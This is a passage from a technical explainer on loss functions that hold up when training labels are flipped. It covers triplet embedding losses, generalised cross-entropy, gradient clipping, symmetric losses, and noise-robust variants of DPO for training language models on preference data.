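Researchers disagree about whether t-STE is robust. Van der Maaten and Weinberger wrote that it handles noise well, and Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*, describe it as the more robust version of STE. Amid and colleagues found that its performance deteriorated quickly when they reversed some triplets. They blamed the lack of a cap on the loss, which lets a noisy triplet with a very low probability dominate the objective.

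The slopes settle much of this. Suppose the embedding violates a triplet, with k close to i and j far away, and j then moves even further off. The pull on j is the slope of the loss in a:

- STE: 2a(1 − p), which approaches 2a.
- t-STE: 2a/(2 + a² + b²), which approaches 2/a.
- t-ETE with t = t′ = 2: 2a(1 + b²)/(2 + a² + b²)², which approaches 2(1 + b²)/a³.

So the pull grows in proportion to a in STE, falls like 1/a in t-STE and falls like 1/a³ in t-ETE. The 1/a³ rate is the same for any t = t′ above 1, including the 1.7 that Amid and colleagues used in their noise tests. The t-STE loss still rises without limit, roughly as 2 log a, even though its pull on j shrinks.

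Van der Maaten and Weinberger state STE's objective as the sum of log p, whose slope grows with a. They describe the gradient as nearly zero when a triplet is strongly violated, but that is true of the slope of p, not of log p.

The pull on j is only half of the gradient, because training also pushes k away from i. The next table gives the pull and the push for b = 1. Its last column gives the number of correct triplets about the same three objects needed to balance one reversed triplet.

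| Method | Pull on j, a = 2 | Pull on j, a = 10 | Push on k, a = 10 | Correct triplets needed, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STE (t = 1, t′ = 1) | 3.8 | 20 | 2.0 | 10⁴³ |
| t-STE (t = 1, t′ = 2) | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 50 |
| Cap, light tail (t = 2, t′ = 1) | 0.18 | 2 × 10⁻⁴² | 2 × 10⁻⁴³ | 1 |
| t-ETE (t = 2, t′ = 2) | 0.16 | 0.0038 | 0.019 | 1 |

In t-STE, the push on k hardly fades because t-STE is still a logistic loss, with the margin log[(1 + b²)/(1 + a²)] in place of b² − a². The weight on a badly violated triplet, 1 − p, stays close to 1. The heavy tail only makes the margin less sensitive to a distance that is already large. Since k is close to i, the margin remains sensitive to b, and a mistaken triplet can keep pushing two similar objects apart.

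t-STE fails because one reversed triplet can still balance 50 correct ones, even though the loss is only 3.9 at a = 10. This refines the explanation that the failure comes from having no cap on the loss. Capping multiplies the whole gradient by p^(t−1), which is about 0.02 at t = 2 and a = 10, so it reduces both the push on k and the pull on j.

A heavy tail is still useful when the loss is capped. With t = 2 and t′ = 1, the pull on a distant j is effectively zero, so training could never correct the position of an object that started in the wrong place. Van der Maaten and Weinberger worried about this kind of rapid decay. A heavy tail leaves a small pull on distant objects, which is stronger than they would otherwise get in a capped loss, though weaker than they would get in an uncapped one.

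Starting conditions matter for the same reason. t-ETE begins with all the points bunched together, so no triplet is badly violated at first. Van der Maaten and Weinberger observed that, from such a start, a triplet can become strongly violated only if it contradicts several others. That gives some justification for ignoring it, but its label may still be correct, as the clock-face judgement shows. With t = t′ = 2, the pull on that judgement drops from 22 to 0.03. This is arguably still the best outcome, because no arrangement on a line satisfies all such judgements.

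Amid and Warmuth (2018), in *A more globally accurate dimensionality reduction method using triplets*, varied the two temperatures separately when drawing a map of handwritten digits. Raising t′ with t fixed at 1 separated the groups better but left clutter from unsatisfied triplets. Raising t with t′ fixed at 2 reduced the clutter. This is direct evidence that the cap and the tail have different effects, though the comparison was by eye. The triplets also came from distances between images, so the conflicts were due to flattening the data, not to careless raters. Amid and Warmuth (2019), in *TriMap*, kept the t = t′ = 2 loss, weighted each triplet, and used it to map up to 11 million points.

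A similar division appears in ordinary classification. *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences* (Amid, Warmuth and colleagues, 2019) trained a small network to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the wrong labels lay far from the boundary, a cap alone was enough to keep the boundary in place. When they lay close to it, a heavy-tailed probability function was enough, and randomly placed wrong labels required both. Wrong labels near the boundary correspond to mislabeled near-ties in comparison data, where a cap gives little protection because the model assigns neither answer a low probability.

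### One loss with several names

The capped loss is not specific to triplets. In t-ETE, the probability of the rater's choice is p = 1/(1 + ℓ), so 1 + ℓ = 1/p. For a pairwise comparison under the Bradley–Terry model, ℓ is e^(−z) and the same relation holds with p = σ(z). Substituting 1/p into the generalised logarithm gives

log_t(1/p) = (1 − p^(t−1))/(t − 1).

If we write q for t − 1, this loss is (1 − p^q)/q, known as generalised cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) proposed it for image classifiers in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. They derived it from the Box–Cox transformation, a family of power functions that statisticians use to reshape data. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes −log p, the logistic loss for a comparison and cross-entropy in classification. At q = 1, it becomes 1 − p, the sigmoid loss.

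Classification papers call 1 − p the unhinged loss or, up to a constant factor, the mean absolute error. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) equate the whole family with the α-losses, where q = (α − 1)/α. A loss with t = 1.5 therefore has q = 0.5 and α = 2.

The bi-tempered loss uses another convention, which is easy to get wrong in code. It applies the generalised logarithm to p instead of 1/p, and its capping temperature must be below 1. A capping temperature of 0.2 gives the same ceiling as t = 1.8 in the form used here, although the bi-tempered loss also has a correction term. log_t(1/p) generally differs from −log_t(p), so the two forms are not interchangeable. At t = 2, the first is 1 − p, while the second is 1/p − 1, which equals e^(−z), the uncapped exponential loss.

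The gradient weight follows from the chain rule. The slope of the capped loss in p has size p^(t−2), and the slope of p in the margin is p(1 − p). Their product is

p^(t−1)(1 − p).

The first factor is the reduction from the cap, and the second is the logistic weight. Their product, the overall weight on a judgement, is greatest at a margin of z = log(t − 1) and falls as the margin becomes more negative. The peak is at −2.3 for t = 1.1, −0.7 for t = 1.5 and 0 for t = 2. Raising t lowers the ceiling on the loss and also makes the weight start falling at a milder disagreement.

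### The 1,000 comparisons under a cap

In the earlier example, 990 correct judgements have a margin of +6 and ten flipped ones a margin of −6. Capping changes the balance between them as follows:

| t | Cap | Total weight, 990 correct | Total weight, ten flipped | Correct judgements that one flip offsets | Flipped labels' share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2.4 | 10 | 403 | 96% |
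| 1.1 | 10 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 221 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.50 | 20 | 89% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.025 | 1 | 80% |

The correct judgements keep nearly all their weight, because their p is close to 1 and so is p^(t−1). The flipped judgements lose 95% of their weight at t = 1.5 and 99.75% at t = 2.

A cap alone does not stop the flipped judgements from dominating, though. At t = 1.1 the loss is capped, but the ten flipped judgements still pull more than twice as hard as the 990 correct ones. At these margins, the correct judgements pull harder only when t is above about 1.23. Share of the loss is again a poor guide to pull, since at t = 2 the flipped judgements still make up 80% of the loss but only 1% of the pull.

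The 1% follows from the weight at t = 2, which is p(1 − p). This weight is the same at −6 as at +6, so each flipped judgement offsets exactly one correct judgement with a margin of the same size. The loss is symmetric, which also leads to a formal guarantee against random flips.

The cap matters much less early in training and becomes important only once the model's predictions are confident. With margins of ±1, the correct judgements already dominate under the logistic loss, and at t = 2 they outweigh the incorrect ones by 195 to 2.

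Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a harsher version, which makes the loss flat below a chosen probability k, so that judgements below that point have zero weight. They set k to 0.5 in their experiments. In a comparison between two options, that threshold would exclude every judgement the model disagrees with. They recognised that this could discard most of the data at the start of training, when few predictions are confident, so their procedure alternates between fitting the model and choosing which examples to keep.

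### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping, a common safeguard in neural-network training, sounds like capping but limits the gradient instead of the loss. It scales down any gradient vector longer than a threshold τ. Developers use it mainly to keep training stable. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) showed in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that in general it does not protect against flipped judgements, even though these tend to have large gradients.

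The simplest form of clipping limits each judgement's logistic gradient weight to the smaller of 1 − p and τ. Beyond that threshold the loss is linear and has no upper bound. With τ = 0.5, the ten flipped judgements in the example have a total weight of 5, still about twice that of the 990 correct ones. With τ = 0.1, their total falls to 1.0, less than that of the correct ones. But the flipped judgements keep that weight however confident the model becomes, while the weight of the correct ones continues to shrink and would total only 0.33 at margins of ±8.

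Menon and colleagues proved that, whatever threshold this kind of clipping uses, there is a dataset that a linear classifier would separate perfectly with correct labels, but on which random label flips make the best clipped fit no better than guessing. The proof relies on the fact that a convex loss stays convex after this kind of clipping. They also ran 500 trials on 1,000 simulated points with 45% of the labels flipped. The logistic loss and its clipped version both did badly, while a modified form of clipping often came close to perfect accuracy.

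The modification is to clip the slope with respect to p, before the conversion from margin to probability enters the calculation. The slope of −log p has size 1/p, and the modified method limits that to τ. The gradient weight is then

- 1 − p, when p is at least 1/τ;
- τp(1 − p), when p is below 1/τ.

The second expression approaches zero as p does. Clipping at this point therefore caps the loss at 1 + log τ, which is 3.3 when τ is 10. With that τ, the logistic loss is unchanged for every judgement to which the model gives a probability of at least 10%. In the 1,000-comparison example, the ten flipped judgements would have a total weight of 0.25.

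Results on real images are less clear-cut than the proof. With 40% of the training labels corrupted on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Menon and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 61.4% with ordinary cross-entropy, 56.7% with standard clipping and 83.6% with the modified version. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, standard clipping cut accuracy from 66.6% to 28.8% even with no corrupted labels. Their threshold evidently hampered learning in general, so these figures are weak evidence about how a milder threshold would perform.

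*Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a training method that estimates gradients from changes in the loss. Clipping kept test accuracy higher until 50% of the labels were corrupted, and corrupted examples triggered clipping significantly more often than the others. This is compatible with the proof by Menon and colleagues that clipping fails on some datasets, because they also said that it may work better on real data.

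Standard clipping has another weakness when training uses batches, as it usually does. It clips the average gradient of the whole batch, so when it shrinks that gradient, it reduces the contributions of correct and flipped judgements by the same factor. A flipped judgement that dominates its batch still dominates it after clipping, although the step is shorter.

In the modified version, τ is hard to choose. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, argue that no fixed value suits the whole of training, because the gradients of correct and wrong labels both shift as the model learns. At each step, their method estimates which losses probably come from wrong labels, then sets τ to keep the average gradient of that group close to that of the rest. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels flipped at random, the method barely raised accuracy, from 84.6% with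 a fixed τ to 85.2%. When the errors depended on the class, it raised accuracy from 59.0% to 81.5%.

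## When is a loss provably unaffected by flipped labels?

A symmetric loss guarantees that flipped judgements don't change the fitted model, at least if the flips are random. A cap only limits how much a flipped judgement can influence the model. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every z. The sigmoid loss, 1 − p, is symmetric with K = 1, because reversing a judgement turns p into 1 − p.

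### Why the minimum stays put

At a noise rate of ε, a judgement whose correct label gives a margin of z has an expected loss of

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z).

For a symmetric loss, ℓ(−z) is K − ℓ(z), so this becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε[K − ℓ(z)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

The same relation holds for the average over all judgements, so every model's loss is multiplied by 1 − 2ε and then increased by the constant εK. As long as ε is below one half, the model with the lowest loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest expected loss on flipped ones.

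For example, suppose two models have average sigmoid losses of 0.05 and 0.20 on clean labels. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the losses become 0.14 and 0.26, and if 40% are flipped, they become 0.41 and 0.44. The better model still has the lower loss, but at 40% the gap has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.03, which makes the models harder to tell apart when data are limited.

Flipped labels do affect the logistic loss. Flipping the label on a pair with margin z raises its loss by exactly z, so with flip probability ε the expected loss is ℓ(z) + εz. Averaged over the data, random flips add ε times the average margin, which penalises confidence. With clean labels, a model that gives every correct choice a margin of 6 has a lower loss than one that gives it a margin of 2 (0.002 against 0.13). With 10% flips, it has a higher loss (0.60 against 0.33). The expected loss for a single pair is lowest at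 a margin of log[(1 − ε)/ε], or 2.2 at ε = 0.1. Limiting margins in this way doesn't harm the ranking if the model can set each one separately, but it can if reducing one margin changes the others.

The proof also covers triplets, since swapping j and k turns p into 1 − p. t-ETE is therefore symmetric at t = 2, but not at t = 1.7, the value Amid and colleagues used in their noise tests. In *Theoretical Guarantees of Deep Embedding Losses Under Label Noise*, Le and Odobez (2018) studied a harder case, where a program builds triplets from class labels and one mislabeled item corrupts every triplet that contains it. They proved that a triplet loss linear in the distances keeps its minimum if training uses one dissimilar item per similar pair and the clean solution separates the classes well enough. The common practice of focusing training on the hardest triplets lowers the noise rate their proof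 allows.

### One-sided flips

To handle one-sided noise, Nishimori and colleagues label a pair +1 if the response listed first is better and −1 if the second is better, with flip rates ε₊ and ε₋. They then use the fact, peculiar to comparisons, that swapping the two responses reverses both the label and the sign of the score difference, so the loss does not change.

Now imagine swapping a random half of the pairs. The better response comes first half the time, and both labels have the same flip rate,

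ε = π₊ε₊ + (1 − π₊)ε₋,

where π₊ is the share of pairs in which the better response originally came first. If that share is 80% and raters make mistakes only when the second response is better, and then half the time, the combined rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The proof for random flips then applies with ε = 0.1.

The lemma needs a condition on the order of the responses because it averages the flip rate over the whole dataset, whereas the symmetry proof requires the same rate for every pair. The two agree if the better response is equally likely to come first in every pair, as it is when software shuffles the order. They can differ if the order carries information about the responses.

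Suppose a rater always favours GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, and GPT-4's response always comes first and is better in 80% of pairs. The combined flip rate is only 0.2, but every label is wrong in the pairs where GPT-3.5 did better. Swapping the responses cannot correct those labels, and a model that recognises GPT-4's style can learn the rater's bias. The lemma's conditions exclude this case because they require both ε₊ and ε₋ to be below one half.

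### Why the right order is enough

A symmetric loss can recover the order of the rewards but not their size. Suppose a share η of raters prefers A to B. By the same algebra as before, the expected loss on that pair is (2η − 1)ℓ(z) + (1 − η)K. If η is above one half, this is lowest when z is as favourable to A as possible. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, for the common symmetric losses, an unrestricted reward model that minimises the expected loss puts all responses in the true order. They assume that majorities agree with the true reward and that every possible pair has some chance of appearing in the data.

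They also prove that the right order is enough to improve a language model on average. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by w = e^(r/β)/Z, where r is now the learned reward. The average of w under the reference policy is 1, so the change in expected true reward is

E_π[r_true] − E_ref[r_true] = Cov_ref(r_true, w).

If r orders the responses correctly, w rises with the true reward and the covariance is positive. The same argument applies to DPO, where w is π/π_ref.

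The size of the improvement depends on the values of the learned rewards as well as their order. For example, if three equally likely responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy's average true reward is 1. With β = 1, learned rewards of 0, 0.1 and 5 raise that average to 1.98. Learned rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 are in the same order but raise it only to 1.007.

### How random flips defeat a convex loss

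Besides shrinking the margins, the confidence penalty in the logistic loss can make a model wrong on half of its data, as Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*. Boosters are algorithms that build a classifier as a weighted sum of simple rules. The theorem covers any smooth convex loss that never rises with the margin, slopes downwards at a margin of zero and approaches zero at large margins. The logistic and exponential losses both meet these conditions.

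The proof uses only three distinct examples, one of which appears twice. They translate directly into comparisons. Suppose a reward model scores a response as w₁ times its accuracy plus w₂ times its length, and that the correct choice is always the more accurate response. Let γ be a small number. The chosen response differs from the rejected one, in accuracy and length, as follows:

- (1, 0) in one pair, the "large-margin" example, where it is far more accurate.
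- (γ, 5γ) in one pair, the "puller", where it is slightly more accurate and noticeably longer.
- (γ, −γ) in two pairs, the "penalisers", where it is slightly more accurate and slightly shorter.

Any positive w₁ with w₂ = 0 ranks all four pairs correctly. The table gives the expected loss, summed over the four pairs, for three choices of weights when 10% of the labels are flipped at random and γ is 0.05.

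| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Margins: large-margin, puller, penalisers | Correct pairs | Logistic loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.04, 0) | 3.04, 0.15, 0.15 | 4 of 4 | 2.26 | 1.55 |
| (43.9, 0) | 43.9, 2.2, 2.2 | 4 of 4 | 5.37 | 0.64 |
| (2.92, 3.54) | 2.92, 1.03, −0.03 | 2 of 4 | 2.16 | 1.46 |

The last row is the minimum of the logistic loss, and it ranks both penalisers wrongly. Making the model confident about the three close pairs through accuracy alone would require a w₁ of about 44. Each flipped copy of the large-margin pair would then have a loss of about 44, so w₁ stays near 3 at the minimum. The most effective remaining way to reduce the loss is to reward length, which raises the puller's margin five times as much per unit of w₂ as it lowers each penaliser's. The minimum lies just past the point where the penalisers' margins become negative.

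The sigmoid loss is also lower in the last row than in the first. Minimizing it still avoids the error because a flipped copy of the large-margin pair can never have a loss above 1, so w₁ can grow until all four pairs are ranked correctly. Small gradient steps on the expected sigmoid loss, starting from zero weights, also avoid the error because they keep w₁ above w₂ throughout.

Long and Servedio proved that for every loss in their class and every noise rate between 0 and one half, some γ produces this failure. Stopping early does not always help. If the data are rotated so that the bad minimum lies along one axis, a booster that adjusts one weight at a time can reach it in its first step. A limit on the total size of the weights, chosen before training, fails on a similar dataset.

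*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) tested boosting algorithms on a larger version of the problem, with 1,600 training examples and 21 features. With 10% of labels flipped, boosting with the logistic loss got 22% of test examples wrong, measured against the true labels. BrownBoost, whose loss is capped and non-convex, got almost none wrong. With 30% flipped, the error rates were 24% for the logistic loss and 9% for BrownBoost. When the correct rule had a wider margin, boosting with the logistic loss also made almost no errors at 10% flips. The weakness described by the theorem is therefore real, but it depends heavily on the data.

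### Is the loss or the model to blame?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attribute the failure to the linear model. The logistic loss is proper, meaning that a model free to choose its predictions minimises it by predicting the true probabilities. With 10% flips, the ideal prediction for every example in the construction is 90% confidence in the correct label, which still classifies every example correctly. That confidence corresponds to a margin of 2.2, which two weights cannot produce on all of the examples at once, but a decision tree can with a single constant prediction. In their experiments on this data, trees and nearest-neighbour models reached the ideal prediction with each of four proper losses, while linear models fell to 50% accuracy when γ was small enough.

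The papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Long and Servedio had already noted that a model free to choose any function could give every error the same loss by being equally unconfident everywhere. The published version of the reply, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), concludes that neither the loss nor the algorithm is at fault. But the same linear model solves the same problem when trained with the sigmoid loss, so the combination of loss and model seems a better explanation for the failure.

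Reward models have a further restriction that the reply does not address. They give each response a single score, so the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. With random flips, the best margin is 2.2 on every pair, but if A leads B by 2.2 and B leads C by 2.2, then A must lead C by 4.4. Even a reward model that can give each response any score is a linear model in this sense, with one weight per response.

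The restriction can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true order of four responses, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. Raters compare A with B, A with D and C with D 1,000 times each, but B with C only 100 times. If exactly 10% of the labels for each pair are flipped, the best logistic fit scores A at 2.98, B at 1.25, C at 1.72 and D at 0. This places C above B, although 90 of the 100 direct votes favour B. B's score is low because raters mostly compared it with the best response, and C's is high because they mostly compared it with the worst. If all four pairs were equally common, the order would be right. The sigmoid loss doesn't cause this reversal here, because its expected value falls toward its minimum as all four margins grow in the correct direction.

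Neither side's result settles much for large networks. Long and Servedio prove that bad datasets exist, but a network that learns its own features is much less constrained than a model with two weights. Many preference datasets also contain only one pair per prompt, so there are no chains of comparisons among the responses to a prompt. Mansour and colleagues assume that training covers every possible input, and they don't consider how well the models generalise. A network flexible enough to avoid the failure of linear models may also be flexible enough to memorise individual flipped labels, which would lower a proper loss on the training data.

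### Symmetric, capped and redescending losses

The three properties are easy to confuse because the sigmoid loss has all of them. The table distinguishes them by showing the sum of each loss at z and −z, which is constant only for a symmetric loss.

| Loss | Formula | Sum at z = 0 | Sum at z = 6 | Capped | Redescending | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −log p | 1.39 | 6.00 | No | No | No |
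| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 2 | 7 | No | No | No |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 2 | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Log of logistic | log(1 − log p) | 1.05 | 1.95 | No | Yes | No |
| Intermediate t (1.5) | 2(1 − √p) | 1.17 | 1.90 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ramp | (1 − z)/2, kept between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sigmoid | 1 − p | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Unhinged" here means the straight line 1 − z, not the sigmoid loss that sometimes goes by the same name.

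A symmetric loss that never goes below zero is capped at K, because ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) add up to K. The unhinged loss can grow without a cap only because it becomes negative at margins above 1. A convex symmetric loss must be a straight line. If ℓ(z) is convex, so is ℓ(−z), but symmetry makes ℓ(−z) equal to K − ℓ(z), which is concave, and only a straight line is both convex and concave.

Losses with t between 1 and 2 have a weaker guarantee. At t = 1.5 the sum always lies between 1.17 and 2, so flips can shift the comparison between two models by at most 0.83ε. The best fit to the flipped labels therefore has an expected clean loss at most 0.83ε/(1 − 2ε) above the minimum. At ε = 0.1 this bound is 0.10, while a model that is indifferent about every pair has a loss of 0.59. At t = 1.1 and the same ε, the bound is 1.08, which is useless because even an indifferent model has a loss of only 0.67.

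### A noise guarantee is not an accuracy guarantee

The symmetry proof compares a model trained on flipped labels with one trained on clean labels, and both models may be bad. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) demonstrates this with the unhinged loss, which other researchers proposed in 2015 to get around the theorem on convex losses.

The unhinged loss gives every judgement a gradient weight of 1, whether the model gets it right or wrong. If a linear model's weight vector has a maximum length, the best fit points in the direction of the average example. Long and Servedio place a quarter of the data at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ), all with the same label. The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly. With γ = 0.05, however, the average example is (0.288, 0.200), which gives the third group a score of 0.288 × 0.05 − 0.200 × 0.10 = −0.006.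 The best fit therefore misclassifies half the data even when no labels are flipped. Random flips don't change this result, as the proof shows.

The third group is misclassified because its examples are short vectors, while those in the other two groups are long. A loss that gave misclassified examples more weight than correct ones would fix the error, but the unhinged loss keeps increasing margins that are already large. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, so the counterexample shows a limit of the guarantee but is little evidence about typical performance.

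The sigmoid loss has some of the same weakness at small margins. Near z = 0 it is almost a straight line with a slope of −1/4, and at the DPO margin of 0.14 from the earlier example its gradient weight is still 0.249. The weight on well-fitted judgements starts to fall substantially only once their margins have grown.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof concerns expected losses, which assumes infinitely many judgements. In a real dataset, a pair often has only one label, which is either correct or flipped. A large network can fit both correct and flipped labels, bringing the loss on each close to zero, even when the loss is symmetric. Nishimori and colleagues state that their guarantee of policy improvement does not fully extend to finite samples.

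The proof also assumes that training finds the minimum. A redescending loss makes the minimum harder to find, because training with it barely corrects a judgement that starts at a very negative margin. The minimum for a free pair also lies at an infinite margin, so no real training run reaches it.

The assumption that flips are independent of the pair is probably the least realistic. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that raters make more mistakes on similar responses. If pair i has its own flip rate εᵢ, the expected symmetric loss on it is

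(1 − 2εᵢ)ℓ(zᵢ) + εᵢK.

When flip rates differ between pairs, so do the pairs' weights in the loss. A near-tie with a flip rate of 45% keeps a tenth of its weight, while an easy pair with a rate of 5% keeps nine tenths. If one model minimizes the clean loss on every pair, it remains the best because all the weights are still positive. If lowering the loss on some pairs raises it on others, the new weights can change which model fits best.

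A flip rate above one half makes the weight negative, so the loss favours the wrong answer. This happens when raters share a bias, such as choosing the longer response even when it is worse. It also happened in the earlier example of the reward model that learned to give responses with tables higher scores, where the flip rate among pairs with tables was 100%.

### What theory says about finite training

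In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse training with a finite number of judgements and a limited number of steps, instead of assuming infinite data and exact minimisation. Their theorem covers DPO and two related methods, IPO, which uses a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. None of the three losses is symmetric.

The setting is simple. Each prompt becomes a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the points form two clusters. In one cluster the correct response is a particular token (a word or part of a word), and in the other it is a different token. If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, Im and Li prove that with high probability the error on new prompts stays close to zero, provided that

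ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + c)/c) √(log N / N) ),

where N is the number of judgements and c measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. The O means that the proof fixes this term only up to a constant factor. With more data, the tolerable noise rate approaches one half.

A convex loss can have such a guarantee because training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. At small margins the logistic loss is nearly symmetric, and the sum ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) rises only from 1.386 at zero to 1.391 at a margin of 0.14. The confidence penalty that Long and Servedio's construction relies on is therefore still very small. This does not contradict Long and Servedio's result on early stopping, because their data doesn't form the compact, well-separated clusters that Im and Li assume.

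The number of judgements needed grows at least in proportion to 1/[c²(1 − 2ε)²], apart from logarithmic factors. Raising the noise rate from 10% to 40% therefore multiplies this minimum by 16. This happens because flips multiply the average signal by 1 − 2ε but leave the random variation about as large. The same problem arises with a symmetric loss, because flips shrink the gap in loss between good and bad models by the same factor.

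Im and Li checked the prediction by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open language model, on sets of statements about an AI system's behaviour, with labels flipped at rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy stayed high at higher noise rates for a behaviour whose two clusters were 18.3 units apart than for one whose clusters were 5.1 apart. In both cases it fell roughly in a straight line as the rate approached 50%. Choosing between two fixed tokens is much simpler than comparing two long responses, so the formula is a better guide to how noise and sample size trade off than to how many labels a real project needs. Im and Li leave noise-robust losses to future work, and their theorem does not show whether a symmetric loss would tolerate more flips in the same number of steps.

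## How do the losses used to train language models treat a mislabelled pair?

When DPO training starts, the language model is identical to its reference version, so every pair, flipped or not, has a margin of 0 and a p of 0.5. As the model learns from the other pairs what people prefer, a flipped pair's margin turns negative, and the loss then determines how hard the flipped label pulls the model back. Researchers have proposed many replacements for DPO's logistic loss, but some of those with "robust" in their names make a flipped label pull harder than the logistic loss does.

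In the table, ε is the noise rate the developer assumes. A positive weight means the judgement pushes its margin up, towards the recorded label.

| Objective | Loss on one judgement | Loss as z → −∞ | Gradient weight | Weight as z → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log p | No limit | 1 − p | 1 |
| IPO | (z − ½)²/β² | No limit | (1 − 2z)/β² | Grows without limit |
| Conservative DPO | −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p) | No limit | 1 − p − ε | 1 − ε |
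| Robust DPO | [−(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)]/(1 − 2ε) | No limit | 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) | (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) |
| ROPO | −a log p + b(1 − p) | No limit | a(1 − p) + bp(1 − p) | a |
| Dr. DPO | −β′ log(average of p^(1/β′) over all judgements) | Limited | Proportional to p^(1/β′)(1 − p) | 0 |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 1 − p | 1 | p(1 − p) | 0 |
| SymPO, ramp | (1 − z)/2, kept between 0 and 1 | 1 | ½ for z between −1 and 1, otherwise 0 | 0 |
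| Hölder-DPO | 1 − (1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ) | 1 | γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)² | 0 |
| Lapse model | −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)] | −log ε | (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p)/[(1 − 2ε)p + ε] | 0 |

IPO penalises the squared distance between each pair's margin and ½. A flipped pair at −6 has 13 times the gradient of a pair at 0, but the loss also pushes down the margin of a correct pair at +6, so margins rarely get that far apart. If 1,000 people vote on one pair and ten of the votes are flipped, the best IPO margin is 0.49 instead of 0.50, because the squared loss averages over the votes. The squared loss does serious harm only when a flipped pair differs from the rest and nothing else keeps its margin near ½.

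ROPO (robust preference optimisation) adds the logistic and sigmoid losses, weighted by positive constants a and b respectively. The sigmoid part loses its pull on a flipped pair, but the logistic part keeps a pull of size a, so the mixture is neither capped nor redescending. Nishimori and colleagues describe ROPO as combining this regularisation with two other defences, noise filtering and rejection sampling.

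Nishimori and colleagues introduced SymPO (symmetric preference optimisation), which puts the DPO margin into any symmetric loss. With the ramp loss, a pair whose margin falls below −1 contributes no gradient, and it contributes again only if training on other pairs raises its margin back above −1. With β at 0.1, the two log-probability ratios differ by 10 when the margin is −1.

### Two corrections with opposite signs

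Conservative and robust DPO look alike on paper, but they correct in opposite directions. Flipping a label changes the logistic loss by exactly z, so −log(1 − p) equals −log p + z. With this substitution, the two losses become

conservative DPO: −log p + εz

robust DPO: −log p − εz/(1 − 2ε).

Random label flips already add a penalty on confidence to the ordinary DPO loss. Conservative DPO adds a further penalty, which nearly doubles the total, while robust DPO adds a reward for confidence that cancels the penalty from the flips.

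For example, suppose everyone would choose A over B, but 10% of the recorded votes are flipped. If the margin can take any value, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2. The conservative DPO loss with ε = 0.1 is lowest at 1.5, where p is 0.82. The robust DPO loss with the same ε has no minimum at any finite margin, just like the DPO loss on clean, unanimous votes.

Robust DPO achieves this because its average over the two possible labels is the clean loss. A correct label appears with probability 1 − ε and a flipped one with probability ε. Writing ℓ(z) for the logistic loss, the average is

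{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−z) − εℓ(z)]}/(1 − 2ε).

The terms in ℓ(−z) cancel, and the factor left on ℓ(z) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

This removes the bias on average, but it makes each flipped label pull harder. The weight's limit is 1.125 for ε = 0.1, 1.75 for 0.3 and 3 for 0.4, compared with 1 under DPO. The correction works because it adds the same weight to every judgement, and most judgements are correct. In the earlier example, with 990 correct judgements at a margin of +6 and ten flipped ones at −6, setting ε to 0.01 raises the total weight of the correct judgements from 2.4 to 12.55 and that of the flipped ones from 9.98 to only 10.08. The difference, 2.47, is exactly the upward pull that 1,000 correct labels would have exerted under DPO.

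Conservative DPO does the reverse. Each flipped label pulls slightly less than under DPO, but the correct judgements at +6 also pull their margins down, because the model's confidence exceeds the 99% target. If all 1,000 judgements concern the same pair, its margin settles at 3.9, compared with 4.6 under DPO. The limit of the weight alone is therefore a poor guide to how far flipped labels move the fit.

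Robust DPO needs enough correct judgements about similar pairs to offset the flipped ones. In the earlier example where a reward model learned to favour tables, all ten pairs involving a table had flipped labels, so robust DPO would have strengthened the error.

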